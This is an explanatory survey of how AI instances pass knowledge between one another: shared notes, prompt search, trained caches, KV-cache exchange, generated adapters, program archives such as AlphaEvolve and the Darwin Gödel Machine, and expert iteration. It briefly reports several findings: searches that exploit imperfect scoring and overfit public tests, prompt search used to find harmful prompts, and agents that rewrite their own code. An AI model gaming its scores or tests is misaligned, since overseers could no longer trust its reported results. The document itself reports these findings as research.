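In one XferAgent experiment, average accuracy on 60 new questions rose from 40.4% with two contributing agents to 47.2% with four and 55.0% with eight. Each agent added experience from 20 questions, so the pool of experience grew with the number of agents. This suggests that a larger pool is more useful, but one agent working through 160 questions might have built an equally good one.

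Eight agents are also far fewer than a company might run. The blog post *When Memories Get Good* argues that long contexts and good notes could replace weight updates for most practical purposes. In its example, an instance has a context window of a million tokens and reserves half of it for the current task. If the instance completes ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the other half will last 50 days, by which time a new model may arrive and condense the notes.

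A thousand instances writing to a common store at that rate would fill the same space in 72 minutes. They would have to keep most of their notes on disk and search for the relevant ones, as the post suggests for longer documentation. The store could then grow almost without limit, but the benefit to each instance would depend on how well the search found the right notes and left out misleading ones.

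The post attributes much of the present difficulty to models' limited skill at writing notes. A model has to judge what it knows from its context and what it knows from its weights, then predict how a new instance will react to a few words of advice. The post proposes training this skill with reinforcement learning. After a task, the model writes notes, and a new instance attempts similar tasks and a few unrelated ones with those notes in its context. The reward depends on the combined results, with a penalty for long notes. Including unrelated tasks should teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. Nobody has tested this particular scheme, and at best it would improve the transmission of knowledge that an instance can put into words.

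## Skills that notes cannot carry

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face from thousands without being able to say how. Such skill is called *tacit knowledge*, and it limits what notes can transmit, since a note contains only what its writer can put into words.

Dwarkesh Patel applies the idea to AI in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. The first tries to play and writes down what she learned. The next reads her notes, tries to play and writes more. Patel argues that however many students there were, no text they could write would let a newcomer play well on the first try. He thinks the experience has to go into the brain at some point, and that many skills AI instances need at work are similar.

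The students' notes could fail for different reasons:

- Words cannot describe the skill.
- Words could describe it, but the player doesn't know what to write.
- The notes are complete and correct, but the reader can't act on them quickly enough.

Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. He wrote down the rule that keeps a cyclist upright: for a given angle of lean, the curvature of the path should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. The rule is correct, but people don't learn to ride by reading it.

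The comparison with beginners also somewhat understates what a new AI instance can do. The instance starts with all the skills in its weights, so it may be more like an experienced clarinettist reading notes about the saxophone. How much the notes help depends on how much of the skill is new.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. It has no language, so it can't write notes. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether grandmasters could learn its ideas anyway.

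They defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal states. AlphaZero explores many continuations from a position and prefers one. Let z⁺ be its internal state at some step of the preferred line, and z⁻ its state at the same step of a worse line. The researchers looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that at every step

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Other positions that satisfy the same condition serve as examples of the concept.

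To find out which concepts were teachable, the researchers used an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero as a student. It agreed with the final version on the best move in less than 20% of the example positions. They trained it on some examples and tested it on others. After 50 passes through a small set, it had improved as much as it would have in 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play training. Only 2.4% of the concepts passed this stage. The researchers then dropped any of these that also appeared in human games.

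Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
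| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where a pawn could attack it, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The seemingly pointless detour lures the pawn forward, which weakens Black's king enough that White can later give up the queen and still stand better.

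Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions may not fully capture such concepts. Yet the grandmasters learned from sequences of moves in ordinary chess notation, which would fit in a text file. So text can transmit some knowledge that is very hard to describe, provided it contains good examples and the reader is already an expert.

The study is small and had no comparison group that practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions. The researchers acknowledge that the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Since nobody received a written explanation, the study also can't show that one would have worked less well. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), adds that in the last round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played something else. Knowing an idea was apparently not enough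 to make the players act on it, and the researchers suspect that they relied on familiar strategies instead.

### Better prompts against reinforcement learning

If instances simply don't know what to write, a search for better text should help. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe such a search, which improves a model's prompt and leaves its weights alone:

1. Run the model with the current prompt on a few tasks.
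2. Show a model the full record, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, and have it rewrite the prompt.
3. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, keep it and test it on a larger set.
4. Repeat, starting from any prompt that holds the best score on at least one task.

One of the improved systems answers questions by searching for documents twice. Its original prompt for the second search only named the inputs and the output. The new prompt told the model to look for what the first search had missed instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the first document gave the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region. The model could already follow this advice, but the original prompt didn't include it.

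Agrawal and colleagues compared the method with a common form of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B:

| Task | Original prompt | Reinforcement learning | Improved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
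| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

Reinforcement learning used 24,000 attempts per task, while the prompt search used between 1,839 and 7,051. Each attempt therefore improved performance more in the prompt search, probably because an error message contains more information than a score. But 24,000 attempts is very little for reinforcement learning, compared with the 5.3 million episodes used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The results don't show that prompts would still outperform reinforcement learning after that much training. Reinforcement learning already did better on competition mathematics, where a few general hints are presumably a poor substitute for practice.

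Prompts developed on one model can also help another. Prompts that the search developed with Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0, while prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2. The Qwen3-8B prompts therefore produced 74% of the gain, a fidelity of 0.74. Neither merging nor averaging could transmit anything between these two models.

The search helped with an unfamiliar AMD chip too. Programs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average, even after up to ten rounds of corrections. With a single improved prompt, they used 26.85%. During the search, error messages had triggered look-ups in the technical manuals, and the prompt preserved the lessons. (The researchers developed the prompt on the same tasks they used to test it.)

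A prompt can do just as much damage. When Agrawal and colleagues used the search to find harmful prompts, it added trivia to the instructions, such as the fact that honey never spoils. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

### The same material in context and in weights

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry et al., 2025) compared giving Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the same material in its context and through fine-tuning. One set of sentences described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film called *A Journey Through Time*, and always put the name before the description. The model then had to pick the right name from a description.

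With all the sentences in its context, the model got nearly every answer right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, worse than guessing. It always chose the name of another celebrity whose name had come after their description in training.

Context had a smaller advantage on a set of 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories of animals and objects, where several facts could lead to the same conclusion. Both methods did poorly on categories for which the material gave only one fact. In preliminary tests of an invented mathematical procedure, context again did better, especially with few examples.

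The researchers largely closed the gap by having a model read the material and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as putting the material in context on the celebrity tests, and often better on the category tests. So weights can hold the same knowledge in usable form if the training data spells out its implications. A model with the material in context can work out those implications when it needs them, but it has to reread everything each time. Long contexts also confused the model, so for the largest sets the researchers gave it only an eighth of the documents.

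These tests mostly involve facts, which are the easiest kind of knowledge to write down. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that context probably only lets a model recombine ideas it can already represent, while changes to the weights could form new ones. It also gives the opposing view that large contexts with good retrieval may be enough, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

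The evidence suggests that text works best when the model has the necessary abilities but lacks a fact, a convention or a piece of advice. Text is also better for knowledge that changes often or has to reach a different model. Weights are better for skills that an instance uses constantly, and for skills that consist of many small judgments refined over a huge number of attempts. They also help when time is short, because a model following a written procedure may have to write out each step, which would be too slow for a robot catching a falling cup.

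The coding agent's diagnosis of the failing test suite therefore belongs in a note. Its skill at spotting misleading error messages is probably best passed on through the weights, although well-chosen examples might convey part of it.

### Caches trained on a document

One channel besides text and new weights for the whole model is the KV cache, the keys and values that a model computes from its context. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) train a much smaller cache to replace the one computed from a long document. Training changes only the numbers in the small cache, not the model's weights.

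Training the cache to predict the document's text let the model recite it perfectly but not answer varied questions about it. So the model instead read short sections and made up questions and answers about them for training. As in Cursor's training with hints, a copy of the model with the section in context served as the teacher for a copy with only the small cache.

On average, the trained caches matched the results of using the full document with 38.6 times less memory. They can also cover documents that are too long for the context window. One cache held a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, for a Llama model with a 128,000-token window. With this cache, the model's translations scored 11 points higher on a 100-point scale than with as much of the textbook as would fit in the window. Two caches, each trained on a different company's annual report, worked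 together without further training.

Training a cache of this kind for a model with 8 billion weights took about half an hour on eight graphics processors. The caches in one comparison took up 0.15 to 0.96 gigabytes. Even the largest hardly affected the model's general knowledge score, which was 54.3, compared with 54.7 for the smallest. As low-rank adapters trained on the same material grew to a similar size, the score fell to 45.3.

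*Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) tested questions unrelated to the stored document and found more side effects. The trained cache disturbed the answers more than the full document did, and the model sometimes invented quotations from the document to support its reasoning. Adding a small share of general questions to the training greatly reduced the problem, as did a program that removes the cache when a question seems unrelated.

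Newer work reduces the computation required. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large collections of documents. *Still* (2026) trains a network that compresses any document's cache in a single pass, so developers don't have to train a separate cache for each document. The results fall between those of a model given no document and those of a model given the full document.

A developer could train a cache on the transcript of a coding agent's session and load the cache into other instances. Only copies of the same model could use it directly, because its numbers are fitted to that model's layers.

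### Passing internal states between models

Copies of a model can also exchange ordinary caches, but different models generally need a translator (*See What I See, Know What I Think*, 2026). *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that agents that shared their working memory as internal states were faster and more accurate than agents that exchanged text, and needed no extra training.

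*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network that uses the sender's cache to adjust the receiver's when the two are different models. Both models read the same question. Accuracy was about 3% to 5% higher than when the sender wrote out its analysis, and the exchange was 2.5 times as fast on average. Most of the time saved was the sender's writing time. In one pair of very small models, writing took 1.3 of the 1.6 seconds of a text exchange.

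*Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task, in which each model had only part of the evidence. Its translator, XKV, averaged 52.4, compared with 48.9 for text, and was 6.8 times as fast. Text scored higher on one of the five datasets. XKV had been trained on correct answers, while the models that exchanged text had no such training, which may explain part of the difference.

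In both methods the receiver still reads its own input first. *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (Yun, Lim and colleagues, 2026) removes that step, so the receiver starts from a translated cache. With 32,000 tokens of context, this was 10.7 times as fast as having the receiver read the text. It usually lowered accuracy, however. Llama-3.1-8B solved 85.7% of the GSM8K mathematics problems when it read them itself and 55.1% when it got them as a cache from Qwen3-4B. In a test of group decisions, agents that exchanged caches did about as well as agents that exchanged text (30.6% against 29.2%).

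When the sender was the larger model, a cache could work better than the text. Qwen3-4B scored 68.0% on MMLU when it read the questions itself and 72.1% with caches from Ministral-3-14B. The caches apparently carried part of the larger model's understanding of the questions.

Sending a cache between copies of the same model saves time but adds no knowledge, because each copy could compute the same cache from the transcript. The cache also takes up far more space than the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 tokens take up roughly 130 kilobytes as text and about 4 gigabytes as a cache.

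Translation between many models is harder to arrange. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) points out that methods such as Fu and colleagues' may need a separate translator for each pair of models. Ten models that all send to one another would then need 90 translators, counting each direction separately.

### Turning text into an adapter

Another approach converts text into weights without separate training for each task. *PRISP* (2026) describes Text-to-LoRA, a 2025 method that uses a *hypernetwork*, a network that produces weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes a description of a task as input and outputs the two thin matrices of a low-rank adapter for each layer it targets. Training the hypernetwork takes work, but it can then produce an adapter for a new task in one pass.

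*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) applies the idea to documents, and *Parametric Skills* (2026) applies it to skill files. *Parametric Skills* first trains its hypernetwork to produce adapters that let the main model reconstruct the skill's text. *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights repeatedly as a supervisor comments on the agent's work.

As *vSFT* points out, people can store and edit such an adapter as text and generate the weights only when needed. A skill file may take up a few kilobytes, while an adapter with 0.4% as many weights as an 8-billion-weight model takes up 64 megabytes and works only with that model. Another model with its own hypernetwork could use the same text.

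Generated adapters could help an instance that has good notes but can't apply them quickly, since it no longer has to read them as it works. They are unlikely to help if the notes leave out the important part, because the hypernetwork generates adapters from the text alone. With *vSFT*, a supervisor can supply the missing part after each attempt, but only if the supervisor can put it into words.

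## Archives and populations of candidate solutions

A working program can contain a discovery that nobody has put into words. If one instance writes a program that packs boxes more tightly than earlier programs did, another can copy it and build on it without knowing why it works. Researchers have built systems that collect such programs in an *archive* without changing the weights of the model that writes them. Unlike a memory store for everyday work, the archive has an automatic test that scores every entry.

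A round of the search has four steps:

1. Pick a *parent* from the archive, usually with a preference for high scores.
2. Show it to a language model, often with a few other entries for inspiration, and ask for a better version.
3. Run the new version and score it.
4. Keep it if it is better than what the archive already has, or different enough.

Copying a program preserves its code exactly but can lose the reasoning behind it. The lag is the time it takes to test the program, from seconds to hours. But a prompt has room for only a few entries, so most of the archive does not influence any one step.

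### Copying the better training run

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg et al., 2017) applied a similar idea to weights. Many networks train in parallel, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate. Periodically, each run compares its score with the others'. A run that is behind copies the weights and settings of a better one, changes the settings slightly at random and continues training.

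Suppose run A has a learning rate of 0.01 and scores 70, while run B has a rate of 0.1 and scores 50. B copies A's weights and continues training at a rate close to A's, such as 0.012. This spreads the better setting but loses anything that only B had learned, whereas merging the two sets of weights would have kept part of it.

*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that this process is greedy. Lowering the learning rate tends to improve a network's score quickly, but good hand-tuned schedules keep the rate high for much of training because that gives a better final result. A population that always copies whichever run is ahead tends to lower the rate too soon.

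### Keeping the best of each kind

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps many solutions instead of only the best one. The user chooses a few features, such as a program's length and running time, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell stores the best solution found so far with that combination of features, called its *elite*, and a new solution competes only with the elite in its own cell.

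For example, suppose a program loads boxes into vans, and its score is the percentage of space it fills. The original program scores 60%. The archive has two cells, one for programs that never turn a box on its side and one for programs that do.

| Step | Parent | Change | New score | A search that keeps only the best | A search with the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Load the largest boxes first | 70% | Keeps the new program | Keeps it in the "no turning" cell |
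| 2 | Program from step 1 | Turn boxes at random | 55% | Discards it | Keeps it in the empty "turning" cell |
| 3 | Program from step 2 | Turn a box only if it then fits better | 80% | Never gets here | Keeps it in place of the 55% program |

The search that keeps only the best program goes back to the 70% program after step 2, and it gets stuck if every single change to that program makes it worse. The archive keeps the 55% program because it is the only one that turns boxes, and that program leads to the best result.

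A model that added turning and the rule for it in a single edit would have reached 80% without an archive. Archives should therefore help most when an improvement requires more changes than the model can make in one edit.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes how OpenEvolve, an open-source system, uses such a grid with language models. The grid's features are the length of the code and how much it differs from other programs. A new program enters a cell if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring program. Each prompt includes three to five entries besides the parent, so an idea from one cell can reach another. This may help because the elites of different cells probably have much in common, as Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*.

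### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, used an archive to find new mathematical results. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how a language model repeatedly rewrites a short function and a program tests the result. Each prompt normally contains two earlier versions of the function. The archive consists of several *islands*, populations that develop separately. From time to time, FunSearch empties the islands with the lowest scores and refills them with better programs from the others.

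One of FunSearch's tasks was to find large *cap sets*, sets of grid points with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but in only 4 of 140 runs. It was more reliable at packing items into bins as they arrive. In ten runs, its rules used an average of 0.44% more bins than the ideal number, compared with 4.20% and 3.90% more for two standard rules.

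Romera-Paredes and colleagues also removed parts of the system and ran each version five times on a related problem:

| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program per prompt | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
| No earlier programs, only the original prompt | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to be conclusive, since a system that succeeds 40% of the time fails five times in a row in 8% of cases. But the full system also found larger sets, and removing the earlier programs worsened results much more than using a single island. A full search took about two million programs and would have cost roughly $800 to $1,400 with an open model.

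*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that edits whole files of code and needs thousands of model calls instead of millions. Its archive combines islands with a method based on MAP-Elites. The system's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and the previous record of 49 came from an algorithm published in 1969. AlphaEvolve improved the records for 14 matrix sizes in all. On a set of more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

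Some of this work was clearly cumulative. The program that searched for faster matrix multiplication developed through 15 successive changes. On many other problems, each new search program started from the best construction the previous one had found, so the archive passed on results as well as code. Researchers still use the system for such work. For example, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) uses it to study how fast the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size.

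### Agents that rewrite their own code

An archive can also contain agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple coding agent. In each round, a parent agent edits its own code, for example to add a better editing tool, while the weights of the underlying model stay fixed. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

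For an agent that solves a fraction α of the test tasks and already has n working offspring, the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that scores 50% and has four offspring gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 40% and has no offspring gets 0.27, so the search is more likely to try the weaker agent next. In the lineage of the final winner on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on repairing real software, two agents scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

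Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, then removed or changed one part at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
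| No archive: always continues from the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress. But this comparison overstates the value of keeping many different agents, because the version without an archive could not return to its best agent after a bad change. A version that always branched from the best agent could do so, and it recovered more than 60% of the difference on both tests. The remaining 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot are a better estimate of what the weaker agents contributed. The 8 points on Polyglot are only four tasks out of 50, though three full runs on that test gave similar scores (40.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points).

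Later systems change how the search chooses parents and what it can modify. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by how all its descendants perform. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a version that can also rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself.

### Sharing experience between branches

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent learns from its own ancestors but not from other branches. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) tested sharing between branches. Their system picks two parents at a time, favouring agents with high scores and unusual sets of solved tasks. Each parent sees both agents' past code changes, an attempt by each agent at a task it had failed, and the logs of those attempts. Each parent then modifies its own code.

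The comparison system, modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine, used the same models and number of agents but no sharing. Its best agent scored 56.7% on SWE-bench Verified, against 71.0% with sharing. On Polyglot, the scores were 68.3% and 88.3%. A full SWE-bench run cost about $13,000 with either system.

The history of individual tools suggests why sharing helped. Weng and colleagues identified nine changes to the agents' tools that drove most of the progress. The best agent in the sharing system had eight of them and drew on 17 earlier agents. Without sharing, the best agent had five and drew on nine earlier agents. Other branches had tried the four it lacked but could not pass them on. The two systems also chose parents by different rules, so sharing may not account for the whole difference in scores.

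Sharing also sped up repairs. When the researchers planted a bug in one agent, the system with sharing fixed it in 1.4 rounds on average, while the system without sharing took five. But this test was rather easy for the sharing system, because the faulty agent could learn from a healthy partner.

*MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) isolates sharing more cleanly, by removing only the examples that an agent retrieves from other branches:

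| Test | With other branches | Without other branches | No retrieved examples at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions) | 55.3% | 39.8% | 39.1% |
| SealQA (questions) | 45.3% | 41.4% | 40.5% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 94.2% | 92.3% | 88.5% |

On the two question-answering tests, nearly all the benefit of retrieval came from other branches. The effect on ALFWorld may amount to a single task, since all the scores there are multiples of 1/52.

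Being able to go back to earlier versions can matter more than sharing between programs. *Long Text to Predictive Features* (2026) describes a search for programs that turn documents into data for risk models. The search scored 0.647 without the ability to go back and 0.671 without sharing, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Would a fresh start do as well?

A strong model might find equally good programs without any archive. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. One method asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source archive system, on four of the nine problems. A second method showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, without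 favouring high scores. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

The second method retains earlier work but selects only for programs that run. It did better than independent attempts on four problems, equally well on three and worse on two. Accumulation therefore helped somewhat. ShinkaEvolve's more elaborate selection added little, though ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem.

How people set up the problem affected the results more than which of the three methods they used. On an inequality where lower values are better, all three methods reached 0.3521, compared with the earlier record of 0.3523. After the researchers restated the problem so that a program could search a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482.

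*EvoX* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of archives. In one problem, the goal is to fit circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. These are averages over three runs:

| Method | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 2.491 | 2.556 |
| OpenEvolve | 2.531 | 2.541 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.464 | 2.622 |
| GEPA | 2.613 | 2.620 |
| EvoX | 2.632 | 2.633 |

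Archive systems performed best in six of the eight comparisons among the four established methods and EvoX, but which archive systems did well depended on the model. In a chip-design study, *CoEvoP&R* (2026), a search with an archive of the best scores reduced wire length and congestion about twice as much as independent attempts did. The results improved further when the archive also stored failures and detailed measurements.

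Even a successful search may accumulate less than its length suggests. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each from four systems. The winning program was typically only six steps from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. About 30% of the lines models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

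Much of the late progress also came from fine adjustment. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numerical settings with an ordinary optimisation method, using 24 tests per program. Thirteen of the tuned programs matched or beat the final result of their run.

A larger archive also does not necessarily contain more ideas. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which builds archives of recommendations, the number of entries kept growing, but their diversity changed little after about 100 evaluations. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev and colleagues report that running more AlphaEvolve threads in parallel, with threads building on one another's best results, produced good solutions sooner but used more model calls in total.

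### How far the comparison with culture goes

Human culture accumulates because people vary what earlier generations handed down, keep what works and pass it on. In an archive system, the model likewise produces variations, a test selects among them, and the archive stores the ones selected. An archive can preserve a useful program exactly, whereas people often lose skills they stop practising.

But people can pass on ideas whose value nobody can yet measure, while an archive system needs a score from the start. Novikov and colleagues say that this rules out tasks that require manual experiments. Devising a good score can also be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If the scoring is imperfect, the archive will fill with programs that exploit it. On one contest problem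 that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, ShinkaEvolve improved its score on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden ones.

The gains also often apply to only one problem, since a better cap set doesn't help with bin packing. Improvements to tools can transfer to other models and benchmarks. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.5% there when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the starting agent scored 19.0%. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with the starting agent's 14.2%. But the agent developed on Polyglot with o3-mini, an OpenAI model, gained only about one point there when it ran on either Claude model.

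A solution can also have wide effects if it improves something many people use. Google Cloud credits AlphaEvolve with a scheduling method that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources and with faster code that cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Archives are less suited to most discoveries that agents make at work. The failing test suite provides a score, but once all the tests pass, there is nothing left to improve, and the repaired files are of no use in another company's project.

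The model's weights stay fixed, so it also starts each new problem with the same skills. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) describes EvoTune, which trains the model on the results while the search is running. EvoTune consistently did better than a FunSearch-style search with a fixed model, and in most cases its lead grew as the search went on.

*EliteReplay* (2026) tests whether an archive makes good training material for a model that writes database queries. A model fine-tuned on an archive of diverse, high-quality solutions solved 74.6% of the problems in one set when given 128 tries at each. A model fine-tuned on an equally expensive collection of ordinary correct answers scored 8 to 9 points lower. Neither model got more than 37% right on the first try, but combining the archive with reinforcement learning raised first-try accuracy to 52.5%. The archive widened the range of problems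 the model could solve at all, and reinforcement learning made it more reliable.

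## Self-play and expert iteration within one lineage

A developer can train a model on the best solutions it has found, then use the improved model to look for better ones. This changes the model's weights, whereas an archive leaves them the same and passes good solutions from one prompt to the next. Repeating the cycle of training and search produces a *lineage*, a series of models that each learn from the one before. Later models can contain knowledge that no teacher had when the series began.

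### Search, then training

The method relies on the fact that a model with time to search usually does better than the same model answering at once. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it *expert iteration*. Their *apprentice* is a neural network that picks a move in a board game without looking ahead. Their *expert* is a program that explores possible continuations, using the apprentice to decide which ones deserve attention. Each round has four steps:

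1. The apprentice plays against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position for a good move.
3. A new apprentice trains to predict the expert's choices.
4. The search program uses the new apprentice as its guide, which makes a stronger expert.

Anthony and colleagues tested this on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against unguided search. Doubling the amount of unguided search produced a win rate of only 56%.

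Progress in each round depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice and how much of that advantage the new apprentice keeps. Search takes most of the computing time, but the result for one position fits in less than a kilobyte, so many machines can search different positions and pool their results over a slow connection.

### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. It started with random play and improved a little with each round of self-play (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

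For any position, the network gives a probability p_a to each move a, and a value v between −1 and 1 that predicts the result. The search then simulates 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and produces improved move probabilities π_a. The game eventually ends in a win (z = 1) or a loss (z = −1). Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the loss that training lowers:

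l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a · log p_a + c · ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner, and the second is lowest when the network's move probabilities match the search's. The third penalizes large weights. Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and predicts a value of 0.2. The search gives the same moves probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the player wins. The first two terms are then 0.64 and 1.03. If training changed the network's move probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8 and its predicted value to 0.9, the two terms would fall to 0.01 and 0.50.

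After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program, 89–11. These are the ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

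| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Without looking ahead, the network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 graphics processors. Training had evidently stored much of what the search found in the network's weights. But the program still had to search during each game to play at full strength, since the network alone was rated 2,130 Elo points lower.

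Some of this knowledge was new to people. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences, then shifted to variations that professionals had not known. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted human moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player beat it within a day of training.

### Turning rare successes into training data

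A language model can search simply by making many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, called *pass@k*, is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem with probability p = 0.1 on each attempt has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in k = 20 independent attempts. On 1,000 such problems, 20,000 attempts would produce about 2,000 correct solutions, covering about 880 of the problems. A reliable checker can pick out the correct solutions for training.

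The next model may then solve harder problems. Suppose training raises its success rate per attempt on some of them from 0.1% to 2%. Its chance of solving such a problem at least once in 20 attempts then rises from 2% to 33%, so the second round produces training data that the first would rarely have produced.

An unreliable checker can fill the training data with wrong solutions. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers, 900 wrong solutions join the 2,000 correct ones and make up 31% of the total. On problems that the model solves only 1% of the time, 83% of accepted solutions would be wrong.

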